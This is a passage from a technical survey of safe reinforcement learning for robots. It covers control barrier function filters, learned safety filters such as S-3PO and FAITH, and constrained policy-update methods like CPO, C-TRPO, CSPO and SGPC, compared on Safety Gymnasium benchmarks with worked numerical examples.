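where x is the state, u is the action, f describes how the robot moves without control and g describes the effect of the action. A designer then chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It is a *control barrier function* if every state has an available action for which

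ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x),

with α > 0. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) The condition lets h fall quickly far from danger, but more and more slowly as h approaches zero.

The safety filter changes the task policy's action as little as possible:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x).

This is a *quadratic program*, because the objective is quadratic and ḣ depends linearly on u. The robot solves it at every control step.

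Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, u is its speed, and h is its distance from the wall minus a margin of 0.5 metres. Then ḣ = −u, and with α = 1 the condition becomes u ≤ h. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter leaves this unchanged at h = 2 and reduces it to 0.5 m/s at h = 0.5. Since h can shrink no faster than e^(−t), it never reaches zero.

This property, that a robot starting in the safe set never leaves it, is called *forward invariance*. It amounts to the hard constraint of the first section. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves it for a closely related type of barrier and any controller that always picks permitted actions and does not change them abruptly from one state to the next. Both results assume continuous time, but a real controller holds each action for a short interval, so it needs some extra margin.

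Three further conditions matter in practice.

**A valid barrier.** The wall example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. At h = 4 the filter permits 4 m/s, but a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 8 metres to stop from that speed, so it hits the wall. For this robot, h is not a valid barrier. Subtracting the stopping distance, which is v²/2 for these brakes, makes it valid.

The guarantee requires **an accurate model**, because the filter calculates ḣ from f and g. *Adaptive Robust Quadratic Programs using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2020) includes the true disturbance in the barrier condition but notes that real applications have no access to it. If the robot moves up to 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, the condition guarantees only ḣ ≥ −h − 0.1, so h can fall to −0.1 and the robot can use 10 centimetres of its margin. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for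 Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves more generally that a somewhat larger set remains invariant under disturbances.

**The actuators must have enough authority** for the quadratic program to have a solution. The theorem for multiple barriers in *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) assumes that a solution exists everywhere near the safe set. Even if each barrier is valid alone, there may be no available action that satisfies both conditions when two people approach a robot from opposite sides.

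### S-3PO: a safeguard during training

*Learn With Imagination* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines a similar filter with constrained policy updates. Its method, S-3PO, needs a simulator that predicts the next state, but not the equations of motion. It uses a *safety index* φ, which rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster, and which is at most zero in safe states. Before each action, the filter uses the simulator to predict φ. The action passes if it keeps φ at or below zero, or reduces φ if it is already positive. Otherwise, the filter searches for a nearby action that passes.

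Because this safeguard prevents every unsafe experience, the policy has no violations to learn from. S-3PO therefore assigns an "imaginary" cost, the difference between φ after the proposed action and φ after the executed one. If the proposed action would have led to φ = 0.3 and the executed one leads to φ = 0, the cost is 0.3. The policy must reduce the *largest* imaginary cost in an episode to zero. A trust-region update needs a sum over steps, so Li and colleagues count only the amount by which each cost exceeds the previous maximum. Costs of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 are counted as 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum of 0.5.

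They prove that training with the safeguard causes no violations at all. The proof covers robots and obstacles that are circles moving in a plane, and it assumes that

- the simulator matches the robot exactly
- the robot can produce every combination of acceleration and turning rate within its limits
- the time step approaches zero
- at most one obstacle is critical at any time.

The last assumption excludes the robot between two approaching people.

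The guarantee for the learned policy without the safeguard is much weaker, because the next state is safe only "in expectation", which permits individual violations. The update behind it adds a worst-case error term to the surrogate cost and requires the sum to be at most zero. That sum is an upper bound on the new policy's imaginary cost, which is never negative, so the sum meets the requirement only when it is exactly zero, and almost no policy change achieves this. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to approximation errors and respond with a recovery update, but by this argument such cases are normal.

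### What a perfect filter preserves

A filter that blocks too much can prevent the robot from learning the best safe behaviour. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) study when filtering does not reduce return. They consider the largest set of states within which some policy can keep the robot safe forever. A *perfect filter* leaves an action unchanged if every possible next state lies in this set, and otherwise replaces it with an action that is guaranteed to keep the robot in the set.

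Every action the robot executes is then safe, and every safe action remains available. The filtered problem therefore allows exactly the behaviours that safe policies can produce. Oh and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one, and that a policy within ε of the best filtered return is within ε of the best safe return. The task policy needs no information about the filter, and no policy during training can cause a violation. This ε affects only the return, whereas SAILR's also weakens the safety bound.

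The theorem assumes that the safe set is not empty, that the robot starts in it, that the rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes. The first assumption fails in some simple models, including the navigation task in the Recovery RL example, whose simulator adds normally distributed noise to each movement. This noise has no upper limit, so every action has a tiny chance of pushing the robot into an obstacle, and no state is certain to be safe.

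### FAITH: learning the filter

Nobody can write down a perfect safety filter for a walking humanoid, so in *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) learn an approximation from data and train PPO through it.

They measure safety with a *harm* function, which is positive in unsafe states and grows with the severity of the violation, so its sign is the opposite of h above. One of their test problems is a cart that must stay between positions −1 and 1 and can accelerate by at most 1 in either direction. Its harm is the distance beyond the boundary, or a negative number inside it. At position 0.5 and a speed of 1 towards the boundary, full braking stops the cart exactly at 1. From 0.6 at the same speed, full braking stops it at 1.1, so a peak harm of 0.1 is unavoidable even though the cart is still in a safe position.

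FAITH's safety critic estimates the lowest peak harm that the robot can still achieve after an action:

Q(s, a) = max( harm(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ).

Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk under the current policies, while this critic estimates the risk under the best possible response. A second network, the *backup actor*, learns to find the least harmful action a′. The backup actor controls the robot in some episodes so that the critic also learns about the states this actor would reach.

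The filter is a third network, which adds a correction to the task policy's action. Training minimises

‖a_exec − a_task‖² + λ·max(0, Q(s, a_exec) + m),

where m is a safety margin. The robot therefore needs no model and solves no optimisation problem at run time. The weight λ must be large enough. If the proposed action is one unit away from the nearest acceptable one and Q falls by 1 per unit, the filter moves the action only halfway at λ = 1 and all the way at λ = 2 or above.

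When no action is acceptable, the barrier program has no solution, but FAITH's filter can still use the same formula to search for the least harmful action. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact minimiser has a Q within D²/λ of the lowest possible value, where D is the largest distance between two actions. With λ = 1,000 and one joint whose command ranges from −1 to 1, the gap is at most 0.004. With 29 such joints, as on their humanoid, it can be as large as 0.116.

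PPO then trains the task policy on the rewards from the filtered actions, with no safety term in its objective. As in Recovery RL, the training data include the action the policy proposed, which PPO needs to compute its probability ratios. The filter stays fixed during each policy update and must remain on the robot afterwards.

Oh and colleagues' theorem implies that this procedure would find the best safe policy if the filter were perfect and PPO found the global optimum. Zhang and colleagues state that their learned filter is not perfect and that the deployed controller has no formal guarantee. One reason is that the discount in the critic's training target can delay the filter's response, as it does in Recovery RL. Suppose the harm stays at −0.5 for four steps and then rises to an unavoidable 0.1. With a safety discount of 0.95, the critic's value four steps before the rise is −0.01,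 so without a margin the filter treats the action as safe. A margin of 0.02 would catch this case but not one that starts a few steps earlier.

### Comparison with constrained policy updates

| Method | What the guarantee limits | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, exact update | Expected cost of each new policy, plus an error term | Exact averages, a small policy change and a feasible step |
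| SAILR | Chance of failure after training | A safe backup and almost perfect training |
| ProSh | Expected cost of every policy during training, plus an error term | A backup critic that is accurate everywhere |
| Control barrier function | Every state while the filter runs | A valid barrier, an accurate model and strong enough actuators |
| S-3PO with its safeguard | Every state during training | An exact simulator, very short time steps and one critical obstacle at a time |
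| Recovery RL and FAITH, as implemented | Nothing | – |

The bounds for CPO, SAILR and ProSh all multiply a small error by the length of the task. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, γ is 0.99, and a designer can accept an extra collision risk of 0.001. CPO's excess is at most 200·ε_C in the tighter form of its bound, so ε_C must be below 5×10⁻⁶. ProSh needs an equally small Δ. SAILR's rule during training needs an η below 10⁻⁵, even with exact estimates. Replacing a policy update with a learned check on each action is therefore not enough by itself to make the guarantee usable.

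A barrier function avoids this multiplication because the filter corrects the robot's course at every step. If the robot moves 0.1 m/s too fast, it can lose at most 10 centimetres of its margin, however long it runs. The protection ends when the model error is too large for the margin. If the robot moves 0.6 m/s too fast, h can fall to −0.6, which is beyond the half-metre margin, and the theorem no longer rules out hitting the wall.

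CPO needs no model, backup policy or recorded violations, but it limits only the average cost, so individual collisions can still happen. The barrier theorem rules out collisions as long as its conditions hold.

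## Measurements of what the updates do during training

An engineer cannot tell from the worst-case bounds which approximation caused a particular violation, so several groups have looked for causes in the training process. They compared learned costs with true ones, removed one component of an algorithm at a time, or measured the direction of its updates. These experiments can show that a mechanism operates on the tasks tested, but not how often it determines the outcome on other tasks. The experiments below all use simulated robots, and none covers more than eight tasks.

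### Sampling error in the measured cost

Wagner and colleagues collected 20,000 steps per update in their SB-TRPO experiments, which is 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. If the cost limit is 25 and the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 20/√20, or about 4.5. For a policy exactly on the limit, the average would then fall between about 16 and 34 in 95% of batches.

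The table shows how often a batch would classify a policy as infeasible, assuming that batch averages follow a normal distribution.

| True cost of the policy | Measured cost above 25, with 20 episodes | Measured cost above 25, with 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 0.02% |
| 24 | 41% | 24% |
| 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 87% | over 99.9% |

CPO aims its step at the constraint limit, where the measurement is least informative. Collecting ten times as many episodes reduces the error only by a factor of about three. Wagner and colleagues trained for 20 million steps, which allowed 1,000 updates. With 200 episodes per update, the same number of steps would allow only 100 updates.

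Rare events are even harder to measure. An event that occurs once in 1,000 episodes appears in only 2% of batches of 20. If the robot violates its constraint on all 1,000 steps of such an episode, the event adds 1 to the policy's true cost but 50 to the measured cost of a batch that contains it. About 49 updates out of 50 therefore make no correction for the event, and the remaining one makes the correction suited to a policy far above the limit.

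Wagner and colleagues suggest that sparse costs and noisy gradients partly explain why no method they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks. In the Goal and Push tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 when it touches a hazard and no cost for a near miss. Even on the easier Car Circle task, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while. These observations fit the explanation, but Wagner and colleagues did not test it by varying the batch size.

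### Removing hysteresis and recovery updates

A noisy cost estimate can make an algorithm alternate between ordinary and recovery updates. C-TRPO's hysteresis reduces this by ending recovery at a cost of 20 instead of 25. In the table, the next batch has a 13% chance of triggering another recovery when the true cost is 20, compared with 41% when it is 24.

Milosevic and colleagues ran CPO and C-TRPO with and without hysteresis to check whether hysteresis accounted for all of C-TRPO's improvement. They used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated safety problems, with five random seeds per task. Hysteresis made both algorithms safer and slightly lowered C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had a lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the reshaped trust region also contributed to safety.

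This comparison describes typical runs, because Milosevic and colleagues summarised each variant's 40 runs by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. If a variant failed badly in all ten of its runs on two of the tasks, the average could leave out all ten.

In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a different recovery update. Their method, Constrained PPO, calculates a target probability ratio for each recorded action, chosen to maximise surrogate return within the cost limit and trust region. It then trains the network to reproduce these ratios, without a Lagrange multiplier or a curvature matrix.

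When the measured cost exceeds the limit, Constrained PPO changes the targets. If the policy can get back to the limit without losing return, the recovery update lowers the cost as far as it can without reducing the predicted return. Otherwise, it chooses the step that reaches the limit with the smallest loss of return. Recovery continues until the cost falls to a lower switching level, as in C-TRPO.

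In the two-parameter example used for CPO, with the cost 0.5 above the limit, CPO's ordinary step would end exactly on the limit and raise the return by 0.41. The recovery rule of Constrained PPO would instead choose (0, −1). This step leaves the return unchanged but brings the cost to 0.5 below the limit, which provides a margin for errors.

Xuan and colleagues removed this recovery update on one task, PointCircle, which had a cost limit of 5 and episodes of 50 steps. Each update used 1,000 steps, again 20 episodes. The robot met the cost limit with the recovery update, but when it was removed, the robot earned more reward and its cost rose to 15.

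Random errors in the measured cost would push the policy to either side of the limit, so a cost of three times the limit suggests a systematic error. Xuan and colleagues say this error could come from the network not reproducing its targets exactly or from inaccurate cost estimates, but their experiment does not separate the two. The experiment also removes the recovery direction and the switching rule together, so it does not show which one kept the robot within its limit.

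### Adding noise to the cost values

Milosevic and colleagues also tested how C-TRPO responds to a less accurate cost value function. They added random noise of several strengths to the learned cost values on the AntVelocity task, in which a four-legged robot earns reward for distance but incurs costs for running too fast. More noise led to more cost regret, and the final return fell slightly when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. That is about a fifth of the discounted cost of 25 evenly spread violations, which is about 2.5.

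The experiment confirms that errors in the cost values can cause violations, but it used independent noise, which partly averages out over the thousands of states in a batch. An error with the same sign in every dangerous state does not average out, so it could do more harm at the same size.

Noise also affects the choice of C-TRPO's barrier weight β. On AntVelocity, values of β up to 1 did not reduce the return, but larger values did. Milosevic and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the barrier term, which is harder to estimate than the KL divergence. A larger β makes the trust region depend more on this noisier term.

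### Cost values that are too low

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that the cost values learned under CPO and under PID control of a Lagrange multiplier were consistently too low in several environments. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the learned estimate.

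Gao and colleagues attribute this to taking the minimum of noisy estimates, which favours those that are too low. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. If the algorithm uses this minimum to train the value of the preceding state, the error spreads to earlier states in the episode.

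This argument applies to Q-learning, whose training target contains such a minimum. Gao and colleagues extend it to policy-gradient methods through a result for deterministic policies. However, CPO uses stochastic policies, and its cost value function estimates the current policy's average cost, without taking a minimum over actions. The measured bias may therefore have other causes too. For example, the value function's estimates would also be too low if they lagged behind a policy whose cost was rising.

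The average bias in the cost estimates does not alone show how much the updates are distorted, because the harm also depends on where the errors occur. Suppose the true cost is 10 in a dangerous region and 2 in a safe one. If the estimates are 8 and 0, the difference is still 8, and the policy learns the right preference. If they are 6 and 2, the difference falls to 4, and a Lagrange multiplier would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. The average bias is 2 in both cases if the robot visits the regions equally often.

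#### How MICE raises the estimates

Gao and colleagues' method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an extra cost near places where the robot has already been unsafe:

1. Store the states in which the latest policy incurred a cost, in a compressed form.
2. For each new state, find the ten closest stored states and calculate c_I = √( Σ ξ/(l² + ξ) ), where l is the distance to a stored state and ξ = 0.001.
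3. Add β·c_I to the cost of the step, where β is an adjustable weight.
4. Raise β if the learned cost values are too low, and lower it if they are too high.

Before MICE normalises it, the extra cost c_I is about 3.2 if all ten stored states are identical to the new one, 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1 from it, and 0.1 if they are all at a distance of 1. The penalty is therefore concentrated close to known danger. The robot must violate its constraint before the method can identify a dangerous region, as with the cost shaping that Achiam and colleagues used.

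The extra cost also acts as a safety buffer. In Gao and colleagues' worst-case bound, the allowed cost is CPO's bound minus I, the expected discounted sum of the extra costs. This buffer shrinks during training because the printed rule multiplies β by γⁿ at the n-th update. With γ = 0.99 and no other adjustment, β falls below 1% of its starting value after 30 updates, so the rule can hardly correct underestimation that returns late in training. The proof that the cost values converge to the true ones relies on this decay and also assumes a finite problem with a table of values.

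#### What the tests of MICE separate

In the experiments, the estimation error under MICE approached zero, and its policies violated their constraints less than policies trained with the underlying methods. Gao and colleagues then tried replacing the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. This lowered the return, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3 did. A constant does not change the difference in estimated cost between a dangerous and a safe state, so it cannot correct the harmful kind of underestimation in the example above.

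The other alternative came from TD3, which trains two value functions and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating reward. Gao and colleagues used the higher of two estimates for costs. On two navigation tasks, this reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to the similarity of the two networks. Taking the higher estimate does not help if both networks make the same error.

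These comparisons support the idea that the extra cost must depend on the state. They do not show that correcting the bias is what prevents violations, because the extra cost would make the robot more cautious even if the original estimates were accurate. Separating the two effects would require correcting the value function without adding anything to the constraint.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO using recorded returns alone with a version that also used learned value functions. With a safety bias of 0.75, the version without learned values was safer but earned less reward. Raising the bias to 0.8 in the version with learned values made the two comparable. Underestimated cost values could produce this pattern, but the experiment did not measure them, and adding learned values also changed the reward estimates. The experiment does show that an implementation choice can have as much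 effect as a deliberate change to the safety bias. In a timing test on one task, learning the values made each update take about 30 times as long.

### The angle between an update and the gradients

Wagner and colleagues also measured the direction of updates. For a small step of fixed length, the increase in return is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the reward gradient. A step at 60° increases return half as much as a step along the gradient, a step at 90° leaves it unchanged, and a step at a larger angle reduces it.

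Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO, CPO and C-TRPO on Car Circle and Point Button, with a cost limit of zero for the last two methods. CPO and C-TRPO updates were mostly at 90° or more to the reward gradient. SB-TRPO updates were below 90°, and mostly between 60° and 70° on Car Circle. Their angles to the direction that lowers cost fastest could be larger than those of the other two methods, but stayed well below 75°. Wagner and colleagues conclude that much of the training in CPO and C-TRPO consists of recovery updates, as the theory predicts at a zero limit.

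An angle near 90° to the reward gradient would not establish this by itself, because updates consisting mostly of noise would give the same result. The policy network for Car Circle has about 7,000 parameters, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost always within 1.5° of perpendicular to any given gradient. The angles to the cost gradient make noise an unlikely explanation, because random updates would be close to 90° there too. However, the gradients are estimates, and an update calculated from the same batch as the gradient shares its errors. In that case, the angles describe how an algorithm responds to its own estimates, and the true return may change differently.

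The angle between a plain TRPO step and the reward gradient on the same data would be a better reference for SB-TRPO's 60° to 70° than zero. Even TRPO does not follow the gradient, because it takes account of how strongly each parameter changes the policy. Suppose the KL divergence has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 100 in the other, and the reward gradient is (1, 10). TRPO's step then points along (1, 0.1), at 79° to the gradient, although it is the best step in the trust region. An angle of 60° to 70° therefore does not mean that SB-TRPO wastes half of the possible gain.

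The methods also ran with different settings. SB-TRPO used 50 conjugate gradient iterations, while CPO and C-TRPO used 15. CPO and C-TRPO also used five times as much damping, a small constant added to the curvature matrix for stability. Damping turns a step towards the plain gradient. Both settings affect the angles, so the measured differences may not come entirely from the update rules.

The robots' behaviour on Car Circle fits the proposed mechanism. In recorded videos, cars trained by CPO and C-TRPO moved back and forth near the centre of the circle, where they rarely broke a constraint but earned little reward. The mechanism does not always prevent a good result. On Hopper Velocity, where the cost limit was also zero, CPO's final policies had no measured cost and earned about as much reward as SB-TRPO's.

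## Comparisons on simulated robots

Most evidence about which algorithm produces the best controller comes from simulated benchmarks, where researchers train many algorithms on the same robots and compare their returns and costs. Measurements of single mechanisms do not provide this evidence. The benchmark rankings depend heavily on the cost limit. For example, C-TRPO is competitive with the best methods at a limit of 25, but at a limit of zero its return can be lower than that of a robot that stands still.

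### Robots, tasks and costs

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019, and Ji and colleagues extended it into Safety Gymnasium in 2023. In the navigation tasks, a small robot senses nearby objects with simulated lidar. The Point robot has one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The Car steers with two independently driven wheels. The most common tasks are:

- Goal: drive to a marked place while avoiding hazards and vases.
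- Push: push a box to a marked place while avoiding hazards and pillars.
- Button: press the marked button while avoiding hazards and the other buttons.
- Circle: drive quickly around a circle without crossing the boundaries.

Goal, Push and Button come in several levels of difficulty, and level 2 has the most hazards. In the velocity tasks, walking, hopping or swimming robots earn reward for distance but incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit.

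An episode usually lasts up to 1,000 steps. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, the usual limit of 25 allows violations on 2.5% of those steps.

The Goal tasks reward movement towards the goal and penalise movement away from it, so a stationary robot earns about zero reward. It should also incur no cost unless it starts on a hazard. A trained policy is useful only if it earns more reward than a stationary robot.

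### CPO's early results

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a point robot, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The robots had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe region, or gather apples while avoiding bombs.

On the ant's circle task, Achiam and colleagues also tried subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. With a weight of 1, the ant earned a high reward but far exceeded the cost limit. With a weight of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn reward. A usable fixed weight would have to lie between 1 and 5, whereas CPO sets the weight itself.

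Lagrangian methods also find the weight automatically. In their 2019 tests, Ray and colleagues found that these methods came closer to the limits than CPO did, and they inferred that Safety Gym was harder than the tasks in CPO's earlier tests.

### Results at a limit of 25

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on four velocity and four navigation tasks. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with five random seeds and recorded the final cost, the return and the cost regret. The table gives their results for CPO, C-TRPO and the penalty method P3O.

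| Task | Cost regret: CPO | C-TRPO | P3O | Return: CPO | C-TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 1,324 | 244 | 11 | 3,107 | 3,099 | 3,123 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 1,142 | 105 | 228 | 2,824 | 2,834 | 3,020 |
| Hopper Velocity | 3,568 | 1,056 | 14 | 1,696 | 1,669 | 1,634 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 117 | 186 | 0 | 5,570 | 5,513 | 5,492 |
| Racecar Circle | 2,247 | 1,466 | 1,368 | 29.8 | 30.3 | 0.9 |
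| Point Goal | 2,532 | 2,460 | 1,215 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 5.7 |
| Point Push | 2,701 | 2,626 | 832 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Car Button | 6,067 | 6,300 | 12,134 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

C-TRPO improves on CPO mainly in a few tasks. Its cost regret is 70% to 91% lower on three of the velocity tasks and 35% lower on Racecar Circle. On the other three navigation tasks, the two methods differ by less than 4%. Their returns are similar on all tasks.

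P3O had the lowest cost regret of all ten methods on six of the eight tasks. Milosevic and colleagues say that it achieves this by giving up reward, which is true on Racecar Circle and Point Goal, but on the velocity tasks P3O earned about as much reward as C-TRPO or more. For a walking robot with a speed limit, these results favour P3O, the simpler penalty method.

C-TRPO's final policies exceeded a cost of 25 on Point Push (27.1), Point Goal (29.6) and Car Button (36.8). Milosevic and colleagues nevertheless classify the method as probably safe after training, because they average over all tasks with the interquartile mean, which can hide the worst results. An engineer with a navigation task should therefore look at the results for individual tasks.

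#### CSPO

A second large comparison comes from *CSPO*, which proposes a variant of PPO-Lagrangian. When the cost exceeds the limit by g, CSPO adds the penalty

(α/2) · g²/‖∇g‖²

to the training loss. Here ‖∇g‖ measures how steeply the cost changes with the network's parameters, and α is between 0 and 1. In a linear approximation, the shortest step back to the limit has length g/‖∇g‖, and the gradient of the penalty prescribes a step of α times this length.

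Suppose the excess is 10 and α is 0.3. If the slope is 2, the limit is 5 units away and the penalty gives a step of 1.5. If the slope is 10, the limit is 1 unit away and the step is 0.3. Both steps reduce the predicted excess to 7. An ordinary quadratic penalty would reduce the excess 25 times as much on the steeper slope, so it could overshoot there while barely reducing the excess on the gentler one.

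The tests cover twelve algorithms on nine tasks, with five seeds and a limit of 25. Among the methods that met the limit, CSPO had the highest return on all four navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah Velocity its return was 2,008, below the 2,871 of FOCOPS, which also met the limit.

Some of CSPO's advantages are small. On Point Goal it earned 23.8, compared with 23.1 for APPO, which combines a multiplier with an ordinary quadratic penalty, and the confidence intervals overlap. On Car Goal, PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more than CSPO (27.7 against 27.1), but its average cost of 26.8 exceeded the limit and disqualified it. The uncertainty in that cost was ±2.0, so its true cost may have been below the limit.

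The main experiments also used a different α for each type of task, 0.85 for velocity and 0.3 for navigation. For problems where the designer cannot predict how severe violations will be, *CSPO* suggests setting α automatically to the excess over the limit, divided by the limit, up to a maximum of 1.

The paper measures how often an algorithm violates the limit, but only after the first 30% of training. The measure provides little information about safe exploration because it leaves out the period when the policies are least trained, which cost regret includes.

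*CSPO* also reports how long the average cost takes to return within the limit after a violation starts. Recovery took longer where the cost changed steeply, at 5.3 epochs instead of 3.6 on the ant and 6.2 instead of 2.3 on the humanoid. The paper attributes the delay to smaller corrections that avoid overshooting and preserve reward. An engineer who wants the shortest violations may prefer a different trade-off.

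#### How well the two comparisons agree

C-TRPO met the limit on every velocity task and exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks in both papers' tests, although the papers used partly different tasks. Together, the two results are stronger evidence than either alone.

The papers' results agree less on return. In the tests for *CSPO*, C-TRPO had a lower return than CPO on all four navigation tasks and a 12% lower return on the humanoid. Results for other algorithms differed much more between the two papers.

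| Method on Point Goal | Return and cost in C-TRPO's tests | Return and cost in CSPO's tests |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 20.4 and 28.2 | 22.6 and 26.9 |
| C-TRPO | 20.9 and 29.6 | 19.3 and 24.8 |
| PCPO | 18.8 and 28.9 | 19.8 and 27.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9.4 and 22.5 | 21.8 and 22.0 |
| IPO | 6.6 and 25.6 | 23.4 and 27.5 |

PPO-Lagrangian earned less than half as much reward as CPO in one paper and almost the same in the other. Its cost hardly changed between the two papers, so a more cautious policy does not explain the difference. Differences in code and settings are the likely causes. A new method that beats PPO-Lagrangian by 10% may therefore owe its advantage to the version of PPO-Lagrangian used in the comparison.

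### Off-policy methods and the amount of data

All the algorithms above are on-policy. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) tested off-policy methods, training them for 1 million steps on four velocity tasks and for 3 million on the humanoid and three navigation tasks, with five seeds throughout.

Their method, SGPC, adds a training target to SAC or TD3 with a Lagrange multiplier. It proceeds as follows during each policy update:

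1. Use the learned cost critic to check whether the policy's action has a predicted cost above the limit.
2. If so, sample a small set of nearby actions, 15 on most velocity tasks and 63 on navigation tasks.
3. Choose the action with the best balance between a low predicted violation and a small change.
4. Train the policy towards that action. If no sampled action improves the balance, add no guidance.

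The robot always executes the policy's own action, so SGPC is not a safety filter. It guides the policy only while it learns.

A second multiplier sets the strength of the guidance. It rises whenever the search finds a better action and never falls. If the policy later becomes unsafe again, the guidance resumes at full strength, whereas an ordinary multiplier would have fallen in the meantime.

The table gives the return and average cost for SAC-SGPC, ordinary SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, all with a cost limit of 25 and the same number of steps.

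| Task | Steps | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 1 million | 2,369; cost 35.2 | 1,331; cost 22.1 | 2,886; cost 7.0 |
| Walker Velocity | 1 million | 1,520; cost 44.9 | 921; cost 27.1 | 2,831; cost 1.5 |
| Point Goal, level 1 | 3 million | 7.1; cost 19.4 | 20.6; cost 21.3 | 25.6; cost 12.6 |
| Car Goal, level 1 | 3 million | 12.1; cost 29.6 | 34.8; cost 25.9 | 31.8; cost 13.0 |
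| Point Button, level 1 | 3 million | 12.0; cost 31.1 | 32.6; cost 26.9 | 29.4; cost 14.4 |

SAC-SGPC's costs were far below the limit, averaging 0.0 on the half-cheetah and the humanoid. A guidance multiplier that can only rise would push the policy toward such low costs, so SGPC in effect creates a safety buffer whose size the designer does not choose. On Car Goal and Point Button, SAC-SGPC had roughly half the cost of SAC-Lagrangian but 9% to 10% less reward.

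Individual episodes can be bad even when the average is low. On Point Goal, the number of violations per episode averaged 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7, so an episode with more than 25 violations would not be unusual.

Liu and colleagues also tested cost limits of 15 and 5. At a limit of 5 on Hopper Velocity, TD3-Lagrangian had an average cost of 390, while SAC-SGPC had zero cost and a slightly higher return. SGPC had no such advantage on Point Goal, where TD3 with a PID-controlled multiplier met the limit of 5 with a return of 22.8, compared with 18.7 for SAC-SGPC and 22.1 for TD3-SGPC.

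CPO's poor results in the table are at least partly due to the short training. Liu and colleagues note that on-policy methods may need more steps and that CPO was still improving on several tasks. In tests by Milosevic and colleagues, CPO earned 3,107 on the ant after 10 million steps, more than SAC-SGPC earned after 1 million, and its score on Point Goal rose from 7.1 to 20.4. The comparison at equal steps therefore shows that SGPC learns from less data, but not that CPO would always end up worse.

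Whether to compare algorithms by control steps or by computing time depends on whether the robot learns on hardware or in simulation. At 50 control steps per second, a physical robot takes about 5.6 hours to collect 1 million steps and about 56 hours to collect 10 million. In a fast simulator, computing the updates may take longer than collecting the data.

CPO uses a more complicated second-order calculation than PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, CUP, P3O and PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, but it can take less computing time. When Wagner and colleagues timed each algorithm processing one batch on Point Goal, the other five took 8 to 13 times as long as CPO. The PPO-style methods made up to 40 rounds of updates on small portions of each batch, while CPO made a single large step.

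### Results at a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms under a hard constraint. They set the cost limit to zero, used level 2 of the navigation tasks and trained for 20 million steps with five seeds. Average cost is a poor measure of success here, so they added two others:

- The *safety probability* is the fraction of episodes without any violation.
- The *safe reward* is the average return over all episodes, with the return of every unsafe episode set to zero.

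Here are seven of the methods on Point Goal. The last column divides the average cost by the fraction of unsafe episodes.

| Method | Return | Safe reward | Safety probability | Average cost | Average cost of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.68 | 18 | 56 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.47 | 42 | 79 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 17 | 81 |
| CPO | −1.5 | −1.3 | 0.86 | 9.3 | 66 |
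| C-TRPO | −2.5 | −2.2 | 0.88 | 8.7 | 73 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 2.2 | 0.34 | 88 | 133 |
| CUP | 7.2 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 110 | 129 |

CPO and C-TRPO completed the most episodes safely, but both had negative returns. A stationary robot would probably beat them on reward and safety. SB-TRPO made some progress on the task and still completed 68% of its episodes safely. FOCOPS had a higher safe reward but violated the constraint in two-thirds of its episodes.

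No method came close to satisfying a hard constraint on this task. SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would meet the usual limit of 25, but nearly a third of its episodes contained a violation, and those episodes averaged 56 violations each.

The difference between SB-TRPO and PPO-Lagrangian is more convincing for safety than for reward. Across five seeds, the standard deviation of safe reward was 1.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.5 for SB-TRPO, so the gap of 0.3 in safe reward is only about half its standard error. The gap of 0.21 in safety probability is about three times its standard error.

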